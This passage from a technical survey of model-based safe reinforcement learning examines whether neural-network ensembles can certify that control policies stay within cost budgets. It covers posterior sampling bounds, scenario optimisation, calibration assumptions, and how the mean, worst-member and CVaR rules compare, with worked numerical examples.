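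Later work tried to capture the spread of the posterior around each mode, which plain ensembles miss. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) added perturbations such as dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, and approximated the posterior more accurately than plain ensembles in several settings. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested the idea more widely. They trained 30 networks for each of several combinations of model and dataset, fitted a local distribution around each network, and combined them into ensembles of 2 to 20.

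Adding a local distribution around each member helped small ensembles. With about ten or more members, plain ensembles usually predicted familiar data better, and ensembles with local distributions kept only a small advantage at detecting unfamiliar data. Shrinking the local distributions improved the predictions of large ensembles. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that their approximations may be too crude, or that tuning each member separately makes the combined ensemble underconfident. But their main score measures the quality of the averaged prediction, so the result doesn't show that local distributions are unsuitable for estimating the chance of a costly world.

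Jain and Bates connect ensembles to the posterior without appealing to modes. They prove that, as the dataset grows, refitting a classifier to randomly reweighted data recovers the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is how much knowing the right model weights would reduce uncertainty about the label. They rely partly on this theorem for their view that plain ensembles, which vary only the random seeds, capture most of the uncertainty.

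This argument has a gap. The theorem concerns the exact best fit to each reweighted dataset, and it assumes that the model family contains the truth and that the data identify the weights. Under those assumptions the best fit is essentially unique, so seeds should hardly matter. The part of the uncertainty that ensembles capture therefore arises mostly because the theorem's conditions don't hold. Jain and Bates themselves call these assumptions tenuous for deep networks.

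### Good averages and bad tails

Most of the favourable evidence concerns averaged predictions, which do not require faithful samples. Wilson (2019) says in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that it is enough to evaluate the posterior where it contributes most to the integral. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* points to an even weaker requirement. For the usual convex losses, the averaged prediction never does worse than the members do on average, whatever distribution the networks come from, so an ensemble beating a single network is not evidence of posterior sampling.

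The safety condition depends on a tail probability, so errors in the posterior weights that barely change an average can matter a lot. Suppose 95% of the posterior predicts a cost of 11 for some policy and 5% predicts 22. The posterior mean is 11.55, but an ensemble that misses the second group gives 11. That error of about 5% is harmless for most purposes, including training a policy on the posterior average. But if the budget is 15, the true probability of exceeding it is 5%, while the ensemble's estimate is zero. A designer who tolerates a 1% risk would accept a policy that should be rejected.

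### How much five safe draws can show

Assume now that the posterior reading is exactly right, so the members are independent draws from p(f | D). Fix a policy before drawing them, and let p be the posterior probability of worlds in which it exceeds its budget. The chance that all M draws are safe is (1 − p)^M. If M safe draws do appear, the values of p that remain plausible at 95% confidence are those for which this chance is at least 5%:

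p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/M).

For five draws the limit is 45%, so a policy that is unsafe in 45% of the posterior would still pass a test on five members about one time in twenty.

| Draws, all safe | Unsafe posterior mass still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the designer allows one unsafe draw, bounding the unsafe mass at 5% takes 93 draws instead of 59. In the earlier example, four of the five predicted costs were within budget, so the estimated posterior probability of meeting the budget was 80%. By the same reasoning, the true posterior probability could be as low as 34%.

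In these statements, the 5% is a share of the posterior, and the 95% is a probability over the random draw of members. Simulating each member for longer improves neither, because it only makes the estimate of that member's own expected cost more precise.

The count still has a valid use if the posterior reading is false. Networks trained with separate random seeds are independent draws from the distribution of networks that the training recipe produces on that dataset. If 59 such networks all predict no overrun for a fixed policy, the designer can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the networks this recipe would produce predict an overrun. This bound needs no Bayesian argument, but it doesn't show how often the real car's behaviour falls within the members' range.

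### Policies optimised against the draws

The count of 59 assumes that the policy was chosen without using the draws. In safe reinforcement learning, the algorithm normally uses the members to find the policy, so passing the test on the same members is weaker evidence of safety. A policy that is unsafe on 5% of the posterior mass has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 draws. Among 100 such policies with different weaknesses, we would expect about five to pass, and the optimiser selects for policies that pass with high reward.

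For a fixed list of K candidates, it is enough to make the chance of a false pass K times smaller. With 1,000 candidates, 194 draws keep the unsafe mass below 5%, at 95% confidence, whichever one the optimiser picks. A policy with continuously adjustable parameters has infinitely many candidates, and the scenario approach, also called scenario optimization, deals with some of these cases. Let V be the posterior probability of worlds in which the optimised policy exceeds its budget. If the policy has n adjustable parameters and meets the budget in all M draws, then

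P[V > ε] ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} C(M, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^{M−i},

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws from M. The probability on the left is over the luck of the draws. The reasoning is that the optimiser pushes the policy until some of the draws stop it from going further, and in a convex problem at most n draws can do this. Those draws shaped the policy, so they can't also count as independent evidence that it is safe.

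With one adjustable parameter, such as a speed limit, the bound reduces to (1 − ε)^M, and 59 draws are still enough for the same 5% and 95%. Two parameters require 93 draws, ten require 311, and a hundred require about 2,330.

The bound has conditions that a neural-network policy usually breaks. The draws must be independent and come from the distribution that the claim is about. The problem must have a feasible solution and a rule for breaking ties. It must also be convex, which means in particular that if two settings of the policy are safe in some world, every setting between them is safe there too. Steering to the left or right of the tyres may be safe, but the average of the two drives into them. Versions of the theory for non-convex problems replace n with the number of draws that the solution depends on, and the bound guarantees nothing if the solution depends on all of them.

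A simpler remedy is to optimise the policy on one set of members, freeze it, and test it on 59 new ones. The count for a fixed policy then applies again, however complicated the policy is. But if the policy fails and the designer revises it, those 59 members have become part of the optimisation, and the next test needs another new set.

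## Treating the members as an uncertainty set

An uncertainty set needs no fresh members to guard against policies optimised on the old ones. The set reading requires that

max_{f ∈ F} J_c(π, f) ≤ d,

which keeps the real cost within budget if F contains f*. This holds for every policy, including one that an optimiser found by searching for weaknesses in F. Everything then depends on how the designer builds F from the networks.

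### A list, a range or a band

Five networks can define F in three ways. It can be the list {f_1, …, f_5}. It can be the range, which contains every function whose value at each state and action lies between the lowest and highest member predictions. Or it can be a band, which contains every function that stays within f̄(x, a) ± βσ(x, a), where f̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the members' mean predictions and the designer chooses β.

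Suppose that at some state and action the members predict that a robot will move by 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, but it moves by 0.13. Neither the list nor the range contains the true value. The spread is 0.014, so a band with β = 2 ends at 0.128 and also misses it. With β = 3, the band runs from 0.058 to 0.142 and contains it.

The list of ensemble members almost never contains the real dynamics f*, because one network would have to match f* exactly at every state and action. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) note in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* that functions drawn from a Gaussian process lie, with probability one, outside the class of functions to which their theory assumes f* belongs. Under that assumption, a finite list of such draws contains f* with probability zero.

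The range is much larger, but five members still give poor coverage, even if the posterior reading is exactly right. In that case, f* and the members are six independent draws from the same distribution. For one coordinate at one input, the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the six, so it falls outside the members' range with probability 2/6. Reaching 95% coverage for that one coordinate would take 39 members. If the race car's seven coordinates were independent, all seven true values would fall inside the range of five members only (2/3)^7 of the time, or about 6%.

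A designer can widen the band until it contains f*, provided the spread is not zero where the members are wrong. The price is caution. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, write every function in the band as

f(x, a) = μ(x, a) + β σ(x, a) η(x, a),

where μ is the model's mean prediction and η can take any value between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, at each state and action. They choose η to make the reward as high as possible, which encourages exploration. For a safety constraint, the imagined adversary chooses η to make the cost as high as possible, and can pick a different error in every part of the state space.

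The range gives the adversary similar freedom. In the earlier example, neither member A nor member B alone takes the robot to the hazard at +0.8, and no mixture of them with fixed weights takes it past about +0.63. But the range also contains a function that follows A on the lower half and B on the upper half, and under this function the robot reaches the hazard. Guarding against this function is justified if the real robot behaves that way, but otherwise it rules out safe policies.

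Prajapat and colleagues simulated a car changing lanes and compared their method with an older one that encloses the possible states in an ellipsoid, one step at a time. The older method ignores that the errors at successive steps come from the same unknown function. Its ellipsoids grew exponentially and became too large to compute beyond 14 steps. Their method simulates whole sampled functions, and with enough samples it gave a region narrow enough to stay on the track over 51 steps.

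The worst case over the band is also hard to compute. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) calls it intractable and instead uses an upper bound, obtained by adding a penalty proportional to σ to the cost at every step. If the set is a list of members, the designer only has to simulate each one, but needs some other way to account for f*.

### One close member and a margin

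A list can still support a guarantee if one of its members is close to f*. Suppose that some member m differs from f* by at most ζ in every coordinate, at every state and action. Suppose also that errors of this size can change the expected cost of any policy by at most Δ. Then

J_c(π, f*) ≤ J_c(π, f_m) + Δ.

If the designer requires J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ, the real cost is at most d. The designer does not know which member is close, so the stricter limit must apply to every member. Limiting the average cost would not be enough, because low costs under the other members could offset a high cost under the close one.

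Vignola and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem for Gaussian processes. They make three assumptions to prove safety:

- The disturbances w_t are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviation σ_w in each coordinate.
- The designer knows a prior mean μ and a kernel k, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. In each coordinate, f* − μ belongs to the class of functions that the kernel generates, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and its norm there is at most a known number B. The norm is larger for functions that are large or vary sharply.
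- At least one policy has an expected cost of at most d − Δ_0, for some slack Δ_0 > 0, under every function that stays within B√k(z, z) of the prior mean in each coordinate, where z is the state and action together.

The bound B is the hardest of these to justify. Recorded data can show that a proposed B is too small but can't confirm that it is large enough, because f* may vary sharply between data points. Two further assumptions, about smoothness and the rate of learning, are needed only for a second theorem, which shows that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in finitely many episodes.

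### How many samples make one of them close

Consider one coordinate first. The small-ball probability e^{−φ(ζ)} is the chance that a function drawn from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of the process's mean at every input. The real dynamics usually differ from the mean, so a draw is less likely to land near them, but the probability falls by a factor of at most e^{−B²/2}. With d_x coordinates drawn independently, one sample is close in all of them with probability at least

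p = exp(−d_x(½B² + φ(ζ))).

The chance that M samples all miss is at most (1 − p)^M. To keep it below δ, the designer needs

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d_x(½B² + φ(ζ)))).

Take d_x = 4, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and, for illustration, a small-ball exponent φ(ζ) of 1. Then p = e^{−6}, or about 0.25%, and the bound gives 1,208 samples. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Setting | Samples required |
|---|---|
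| d_x = 4, B = 1, φ = 1, δ = 0.05 | 1,208 |
| δ = 0.01 | 1,856 |
| φ = 2 | about 66,000 |
| d_x = 7 | about 109,000 |
| B = 2 | about 488,000 |

Raising the confidence level adds little to the required number, but a closer match, more coordinates or a weaker prior quickly make it impractically large. The number depends exponentially on φ, which also rises as ζ shrinks, at a rate that depends on the kernel and the number of inputs (state and action coordinates combined). For the common squared-exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, Prajapat and colleagues give an upper bound on φ proportional to (log 1/ζ)^{1+q} for q inputs. The race car has seven state coordinates and two controls, so q = 9. Reducing ζ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the logarithm and therefore multiplies this bound by 2^{10}, or 1,024.

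The number of samples needed can be manageable in small problems. Prajapat and colleagues needed only 70 for a simulated pendulum, with a tolerance of 0.002 and 99.9% confidence. About one draw in ten must have fallen within that tolerance for 70 to be enough. The unknown part of the dynamics was a single function of two inputs, and they drew from a Gaussian process already fitted to 36 measurements. For a simulated car with three unknown functions of two inputs, they tried 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples at 99% confidence. More samples allowed a smaller tolerance and gave a tighter estimate of where the car could go, although the gains eventually levelled off.

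Vignola and colleagues draw their samples from the prior once, before learning starts. Drawing new ones from the posterior in each episode could reduce the number needed, because the posterior is usually narrower. But each new draw adds another chance that no sample is close, so the designer has to divide δ among the episodes. They suggest giving episode n a share of 6δ/(π²(n+1)²), because these shares never add up to more than δ, however long training lasts.

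### How large the margin has to be

The margin translates an error of ζ per step into a bound on total cost. To derive it, Vignola and colleagues replace the real dynamics with the close sample's dynamics, one step at a time. At each step, the two possible distributions of the next state are Gaussians with the same noise, and their centres are at most ζ√d_x apart. If this gap is small compared with σ_w, the distributions overlap almost completely, and the expected cost of the remaining steps hardly changes. That remaining cost is at most T·C_max, where C_max is the largest possible cost of one step, so each replacement changes the total by at most T·C_max·ζ√d_x/σ_w. Over T steps this adds up to

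Δ = ζ √d_x · T² · C_max / σ_w.

With d_x = 4, T = 100, C_max = 1, σ_w = 0.1 and ζ = 0.001, the margin is 200. The largest possible total cost is 100, so no policy could satisfy the stricter limit under any meaningful budget. Reducing ζ to 0.00001 lowers the margin to 2, which would turn a budget of 15 into a limit of 13.

This improvement greatly increases the number of samples, because a smaller ζ means a larger φ. If φ rose from 1 to 5, the bound in the first row of the table would grow from 1,208 to about 11 billion. The horizon also has a strong effect, because doubling T quadruples the margin, and ζ must shrink by a factor of four to compensate.

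The formula also gives a larger margin for a less noisy system, which seems backwards. This comes from the method of proof, which relies on noise to blur the difference between two models. Prajapat and colleagues use a different argument that doesn't need noise. They assume a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. An error of ε at each step then adds up to at most

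ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^{k−1})

after k steps. For their simulated car, with a stabilising feedback controller and a suitable measure of distance, L was 1.0016, and the sum over 51 steps is about 53. With L = 1.1 it would be about 1,280. This makes the Lipschitz argument attractive for systems that a controller keeps stable, but the bound grows exponentially with the horizon when L is clearly above 1.

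### The safety theorem

Suppose the designer chooses ζ small enough that Δ is below the slack Δ_0, and draws the number of samples that the formula requires. The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy satisfying

J_c(π, f_n^m) ≤ d − Δ for all m = 1, …, M

also satisfies J_c(π, f*) ≤ d, in every episode n. Here f_n^m is sample m after clipping to the confidence bands available by episode n.

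One δ bounds the probability that no sample is close to f*, and the other bounds the probability that f* leaves a confidence band. As long as f* is inside the band, moving a sample's value from outside the band to the nearest edge can't take it further from f*, so a close sample stays close. An overall guarantee of 95% requires δ = 0.025, which raises the number of samples in the first row of the table from 1,208 to 1,487.

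The probability in the theorem is over the sampled functions and the randomness of learning, not over f*, which is fixed but unknown. The result covers all qualifying policies and all episodes at once, so the risk does not accumulate over the race car's 75 episodes as it would if each policy had its own chance of failure.

Vignola and colleagues point out that clipping the samples to the initial bound around the prior mean is enough for safety, and the slack Δ_0 then ensures that at least one policy always qualifies. They need the later, updated bands to prove that the algorithm eventually finds a nearly optimal policy. Prajapat and colleagues instead use new data to discard samples whose predictions deviate too far from what happened, with a tolerance wide enough that a close sample always remains.

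### Five networks in place of 1,208 samples

The computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, and the race car's model has 45 inputs once it includes past measurements and controls. Vignola and colleagues therefore switch to five neural networks. They call this version a heuristic that the theorems don't cover. It has no equivalent of the sample-size formula, because the probability that a training run produces a network within ζ of f* everywhere is unknown.

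If each draw has a 0.25% chance of being close, as in the worked example, five draws include a close one about 1.2% of the time, and the 30 samples used in the Gaussian process experiments do so about 7% of the time. For five independent draws to include a close one 95% of the time, each would need a 45% chance of being close.

Trained networks may do better than these figures, because training fits them to the data, whereas the samples in the formula come from the prior. But if all the networks share an error larger than ζ somewhere, none of them is within ζ of f* everywhere.

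Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples than the bound requires were enough in practice. One likely reason is that closeness is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A policy that satisfies the limit under every member is safe whenever at least one member predicts a cost as high as the real one, even if that member describes the car badly. If the five networks predict costs of 9, 11, 12, 13 and 22, the highest prediction covers any real cost up to 22, which is within the budget of 25. However, at least one member must predict a high enough cost for the policy the optimiser selects, and optimisation favours policies whose cost all five networks underestimate.

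### What theorems mean by a calibrated model

Many safety proofs start from the band and assume that the model is calibrated. Curi and colleagues define this to mean that there are numbers β_t such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f*(x, a) − μ_t(x, a)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x, a)

in every coordinate, at all states and actions and in all episodes t at once. Wendl and colleagues use nearly the same definition in their safety theorem, as do As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, which introduces an algorithm of the same name.

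A single miss violates this condition, whereas calibration in the usual sense allows some misses. If misses were independent, each of 1,000 intervals could have only about a 0.005% chance of missing for all of them to hold with 95% probability. The condition also concerns f* itself, but recorded data contain only noisy next states.

The assumption is weaker than it looks in another respect, because it only requires that suitable numbers β_t exist. If the spread is never below some positive value and the error is bounded, a large enough β always works. But if the spread is 0.001 where the error is 0.5, β has to be at least 500, and the band then extends at least 50 units in each direction wherever the spread is 0.1. A useful guarantee requires a known β of moderate size, so the spread has to be large wherever the error is large.

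For Gaussian processes, the RKHS assumption supplies such a β. The version that Vignola and colleagues use is

β_n = B + √(2(γ_{nT} + 1 + ln(d_x/δ))),

where γ_{nT} is the most information that nT observations could provide about the function. With B = 1, d_x = 4 and δ = 0.05, β is about 4.3 before γ adds anything, so the band extends more than four posterior standard deviations on each side. The factor grows as data accumulate, but the standard deviation it multiplies shrinks where the agent collects them.

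Neural networks have no comparable result. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are not calibrated in general, but say that recalibration can make them satisfy the assumption. The usually cited method, by Kuleshov and colleagues (2018), adjusts a model's intervals until they contain the right share of held-out observations. This corrects how often the intervals fail on average, but does not establish a bound at every state and action.

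Assuming calibration is still useful in a theory paper because it separates planning from learning the model, so one proof covers any model that meets the condition. The difficulty comes when the implementation relies on an ensemble for the calibrated uncertainty assumed in the proof. Wendl and colleagues use the standard deviation across the members as σ and report that it gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. This supports using it on similar tasks, but it doesn't establish the joint condition in their theorem.

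ActSafe departs further from its theory. Its theorem uses the band, but its version for camera images defines the set of plausible models as the finite list of ensemble members. Before requiring safety, ActSafe lets the agent collect 200,000 steps of data to calibrate this ensemble. More data can bring the members closer to f*, but a finite list still almost never contains it. The constraint compares the worst member's cost with d itself, leaving no margin for the difference between the members and f*.

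## Choosing between the mean, the worst member and CVaR

To compare a policy with the budget, the designer has to reduce the M predicted costs to one number. ActSafe uses the highest. Other algorithms use the average of all M, or CVaR, which is the average of the highest few. With the same five predictions, a policy can be within budget under one rule and over budget under another, and a policy that is unsafe in reality can be within budget under all of them.

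### The rules on five costs

Write J_m for J_c(π, f_m), the expected cost of the policy under member m, and let J_(1) ≥ J_(2) ≥ … ≥ J_(M) be the same costs in descending order. The policy passes

- the mean rule if J̄ = (1/M) Σ J_m ≤ d;
- the worst-member rule if J_(1) ≤ d;
- the CVaR rule at level α if the average of the αM highest costs is at most d;
- the mean-plus-spread rule if J̄ + κs ≤ d, where s is the standard deviation of the M costs and the designer chooses κ.

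Suppose that five members predict costs of 6, 8, 9, 11 and 21, and the budget is 12.

| Rule | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11 | accept |
| CVaR at α = 0.8 | 12.25 | reject |
| CVaR at α = 0.4 | 16 | reject |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 16.3 | reject |
| Worst member | 21 | reject |

Four of the five members satisfy the limit, so the policy also passes the percentile criterion if the designer tolerates a risk of 20%. That criterion ignores how far the fifth member exceeds the limit. If that member predicted 2,100 instead of 21, the policy would still pass, although the mean would rise far above the limit.

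If αM is not a whole number, the next-highest cost enters the CVaR average with a fractional weight. At α = 0.3, αM is 1.5, so CVaR is (21 + 0.5 × 11)/1.5, or about 17.7. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler estimate that rounds αM up, which gives a less cautious value of 16 here.

When αM is 1 or less, only the highest cost enters the average. With five members, CVaR at α = 0.2, 0.05 or 0.01 is therefore 21, the same as the worst member. CVaR at α = 0.05 can differ from the maximum only if the ensemble has more than 20 members. Five members also tend to underestimate CVaR when α is small, even if they are exact posterior samples. For a Gaussian distribution of costs, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of five draws is on average only 1.16 above it.

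CVaR at level α is at least the cost that a fraction α of the distribution exceeds, so if CVaR is within budget, at most a fraction α of the distribution is over budget. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that people in finance often favour CVaR for this reason, as a conservative limit that is easier to optimise than the percentile.

The same paper builds a constraint on Cantelli's inequality, which relates κ to a probability whatever the distribution's shape. At most 1/(1 + κ²) of a distribution lies κ or more standard deviations above its mean, which is 20% for κ = 2 and 10% for κ = 3. But the inequality requires the distribution's true mean and standard deviation, and five ensemble members give only rough estimates of these.

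The mean-plus-spread rule can also penalise an improvement. Suppose all five members predict a cost of 11 for one policy, and predict 1, 11, 11, 11 and 11 for another. No member predicts a higher cost for the second policy than for the first. With κ = 1, the first scores 11 and passes, but the second scores 9 + 4 = 13 and fails, because its one low cost increases the spread. The mean, the maximum and CVaR never do this, since lowering one member's predicted cost can't raise any of them.

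### CVaR as a worst-case reweighting

CVaR has a second form, which makes its connection to the two readings of the ensemble clearer. Let an adversary choose a weight q_m for each member. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/(αM). Then

CVaR_α = max over q of Σ q_m J_m.

The adversary maximizes the weighted cost by giving the member with the highest cost as much weight as the cap allows, then the member with the next highest, until the weights add up to 1. In the example at α = 0.4, the cap is 1/2, so the adversary puts half the weight on 21 and half on 11. This gives 16, the average of the two highest costs, as before. At α = 0.3, the cap is 2/3, and the weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give 17.7.

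At α = 1, the cap on each member's weight is 1/M, so all members have equal weight and CVaR is the mean. At α = 1/M, the cap is 1, and the adversary can put all the weight on the worst member. Intermediate values of α start from the equal weights of the posterior reading but allow for errors in them by letting each weight grow by a factor of up to 1/α. A policy that satisfies the CVaR rule has an expected cost within budget under every such reweighting. CVaR is therefore a robust constraint whose uncertainty set contains probability distributions over the members.

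The reweighting can compensate when training reaches a basin of unsafe models too rarely. In the earlier example, the basin holds 20% of the posterior but only 2% of training runs reach it, so the weight of those models is too low by a factor of ten. CVaR at α = 0.1 allows for an error of that size because it can multiply a member's weight by up to ten. But this works only if the ensemble includes some of those models, since reweighting leaves a weight of zero at zero.

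Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, prove a related result about errors within a single model. The CVaR of a run's total cost equals the highest expected cost that an adversary can cause by multiplying the model's transition probabilities, provided the product of its multipliers along any trajectory is at most 1/α. At α = 1/8, for example, the adversary could double the probability of three transitions on a trajectory or multiply the probability of one by eight. This is much less pessimistic than letting the adversary make the worst possible change at every step, but the adversary still can't use a transition to which the model gives zero probability.

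Löhr and colleagues make the general point that such a reweighting offers no protection if the true distribution lies outside the set it can reach. They therefore add a credal set, which contains every distribution that the data leave plausible, and minimise the worst-case loss over it. Their rule has one setting for how strongly to focus on the worst outcomes and another for how implausible a distribution must be to be excluded. Depending on these settings, the rule becomes ordinary averaging, CVaR, the worst average over the set (known as robust Bayes), or the worst single outcome (minimax). For an ensemble, the corresponding choices are how to weight the candidate models and which models to include. A more cautious α can't make up for a missing candidate.

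### A true cost above every member

The mean, CVaR and the worst member are all weighted averages of the same M costs, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so none of them can exceed the highest cost, which is 21 in the example. If the true expected cost were 24 and the budget 22, all three rules would underestimate the cost and accept a policy that is over budget.

Mean plus spread can exceed the worst member's prediction. In the example, it reaches 24 when κ is about 2.5. With five members, the highest predicted cost is at most 2s above the mean, so this rule is at least as strict as the worst-member rule when κ is 2 or more. But if all five members predict 11, the spread is zero and the rule gives 11 however large κ is.

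### How often the worst member is too optimistic

Suppose that f* is exchangeable with the members. This means that the joint distribution of their M + 1 costs stays the same if someone swaps the labels, including the label "true". As with the members' range earlier, the true value is then equally likely to have any rank, so, ignoring ties,

P[ J_c(π, f*) > J_(1) ] = 1/(M + 1).

The rate is 16.7% for five members and 5% for nineteen. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) proves the underlying result for exact posterior samples. The result holds for any single number that depends on the model, such as the cost of a policy that the designer chose without using the members. The rate is an average over systems drawn from the prior, each with its own data, so it doesn't have to hold for every system.

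The formula also limits how often the worst-member rule passes an unsafe policy. An unsafe policy passes only when its true cost is over budget and every member's cost is within it, so the true cost must exceed every member's. However, the share of unsafe policies among those that pass can be much higher than 1/(M + 1). If every candidate policy is over budget in half of the plausible worlds, the rule passes only about 3% of them with five members, but half of those that pass are unsafe.

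If the designer ignores the k highest costs, the true cost exceeds all the remaining ones with probability (k + 1)/(M + 1). In the example, dropping the 21 as an outlier leaves 11 as the highest cost, so the policy passes, but the miss rate doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. CVaR at α = 0.4 lies between the two highest costs, so its miss rate is between 1/6 and 1/3. For a symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, the true cost exceeds the mean of the members half the time, no matter how many members there are.

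Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, provide a check on the formula in a setting where exchangeability holds. They sampled environments at random, such as wind conditions for a drone, trained a policy on half of them and tested it on the other half. On the five tasks with 300 test environments, the policy performed worse in a new environment than the level guaranteed from the worst test environment 0.2% to 0.5% of the time, while the formula gives 1/301, or 0.33%. When they discarded the five worst results, the rate was 1.6% to 3.2%, while the formula gives 2.0%. Their formal guarantee was weaker (at most 2.7% with 99% confidence when they discarded nothing) because it has to allow for an unlucky sample and for errors in estimating each environment.

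They could rely on the formula because the new environments came from the same distribution as the test ones. Nothing similar links f* to a set of trained networks. Exchangeability doesn't require independence, as *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model* (2018) points out. The members may be correlated, provided all the correlations are equal. But then f* must be as strongly correlated with each network as the networks are with one another, which is unlikely when the networks share an architecture, a training procedure and a dataset.

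Suppose instead that the members' costs are independent draws from a Gaussian, and the true cost is drawn from one with the same mean but twice the standard deviation. The probability that the true cost exceeds all M members' costs is then E[Φ(2Z)^M], where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ is its cumulative distribution function.

| Members | Miss rate if f* is exchangeable | Miss rate if the truth is spread twice as widely |
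|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 29% |
| 19 | 5% | 19% |
| 99 | 1% | 11% |

A designer who trains 99 members to get a miss rate of 1% would therefore get 11%. Adding members still lowers the miss rate, but much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. Weather forecasters check for this problem by recording where the actual value ranks among the ensemble members over many forecasts. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather forecasts, explains that when an ensemble has too little spread, the actual value tends to fall near or beyond the ends of its range.

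Estimating the spread from a few members causes a smaller error of the same kind. If the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian are known, the true cost should exceed the mean plus two standard deviations 2.3% of the time. If they are estimated from five members, and the true cost is Gaussian and exchangeable with the members' predictions, this happens about 9% of the time because both estimates are uncertain.

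### Policies fitted to the members

Optimising the policy against the members also breaks the exchangeability, because the optimiser lowers their predicted costs but has no direct access to f*. The miss rate can then be higher than 1/(M + 1), even if the members are perfect posterior samples. To see how much higher, imagine optimising a policy on M + 1 exchangeable models and then removing one at random. If the solution didn't depend on the removed model, it stays the same and is still safe under it. If at most n of the M + 1 models determine the solution, the probability of a miss is therefore at most

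n/(M + 1).

In many convex problems, n is at most the number of adjustable parameters, as in the scenario approach, which *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) builds on. With two parameters and five members, the limit is 2/6, or 33%. It rises to 100% if the policy depends on every model.

*Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) illustrates the problem with a point that must stay inside a circle. Each random constraint requires the point to lie on one side of a line tangent to the circle. The chosen point satisfies all five sampled constraints but lies outside the circle, so it would violate 20% of new constraints. In this example, requiring every sampled constraint to hold with a sufficient margin keeps the point inside. Tightening the budget from d to d − Δ is the same remedy under the set reading.

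### Ensemble size as a safety setting

Adding a member can raise the highest cost but never lower it. The number of members therefore determines how cautious the worst-member rule is, much as κ does for mean plus spread. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, give an approximation for Gaussian predictions. Written for costs, it puts the expected maximum of M draws at

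mean + σ Φ⁻¹((M − π/8)/(M − π/4 + 1)).

The factor multiplying σ is about 1.2 for five members, 2.5 for 100 and 3.0 for 500. A designer who trains fewer networks to save memory therefore also loosens the safety test, even if the data and the budget stay the same.

An and colleagues used this effect deliberately to discourage actions that the training data did not support. They trained M value networks, which predict future reward, on recorded data from simulated robots and took the lowest prediction. For one-legged hopping tasks, they needed 200 to 500 networks to reach their reported results. When they added a term that made the networks respond differently to changes in the action, fewer than 50 were enough. The degree of caution therefore depends on how much the members vary as well as on their number.

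The same pattern appears with an ensemble of four dynamics models in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Replacing the minimum of the predicted rewards with their mean made performance fall more steeply on two of the datasets when the policy relied most on the models. Using a single model made it fall earlier and further. The paper attributes this to a policy being able to exploit errors in the mean much more easily than errors in the minimum. These experiments measured reward, so they show that ensemble size affects caution, but not how many members an ensemble needs to keep a policy within a cost limit.

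Adding members to the ensemble mainly makes the mean more precise. The same is true of CVaR at a fixed α once αM is well above 1, when its value settles towards the tail average of the distribution that training produces. With fewer members, CVaR behaves like the worst-member rule, which becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. A claim that a policy is "safe under the worst member" therefore means little without M, and a claim about CVaR needs both M and α.

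### CVaR across members and CVaR of pooled runs

The CVaR described so far is taken over the M expected costs, which already average over the random disturbances. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) defines an epistemic CVaR this way, taking the expected return under each model and averaging over the worst models. Another option is to simulate many runs under every member, pool their total costs, and average the worst fraction α. The pooled version also includes aleatoric risk.

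Suppose all five members predict a cost of 5 for 90% of runs and 65 for the other 10%. Each member's expected cost is then 11, so CVaR across members is 11 at every α, which is within the budget of 12. In the pooled version at α = 0.4, the worst 40% of runs are the 10% that cost 65 and another 30% that cost 5. Their average cost is 20, so the policy fails even though the members' predictions are identical.

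Pooled CVaR is never lower than CVaR across members at the same α. In the reweighting form, the adversary can reproduce any allowed reweighting of the members by scaling the weights of all of a member's runs by the same factor, and it can also shift weight towards the high-cost runs within each member. A policy that passes the pooled test therefore also passes the test across members, but the pooled test may reject policies that satisfy the limit on expected cost. A designer who wants to limit rare, very high-cost runs may prefer the pooled test, but it imposes a different constraint from J_c(π, f*) ≤ d.

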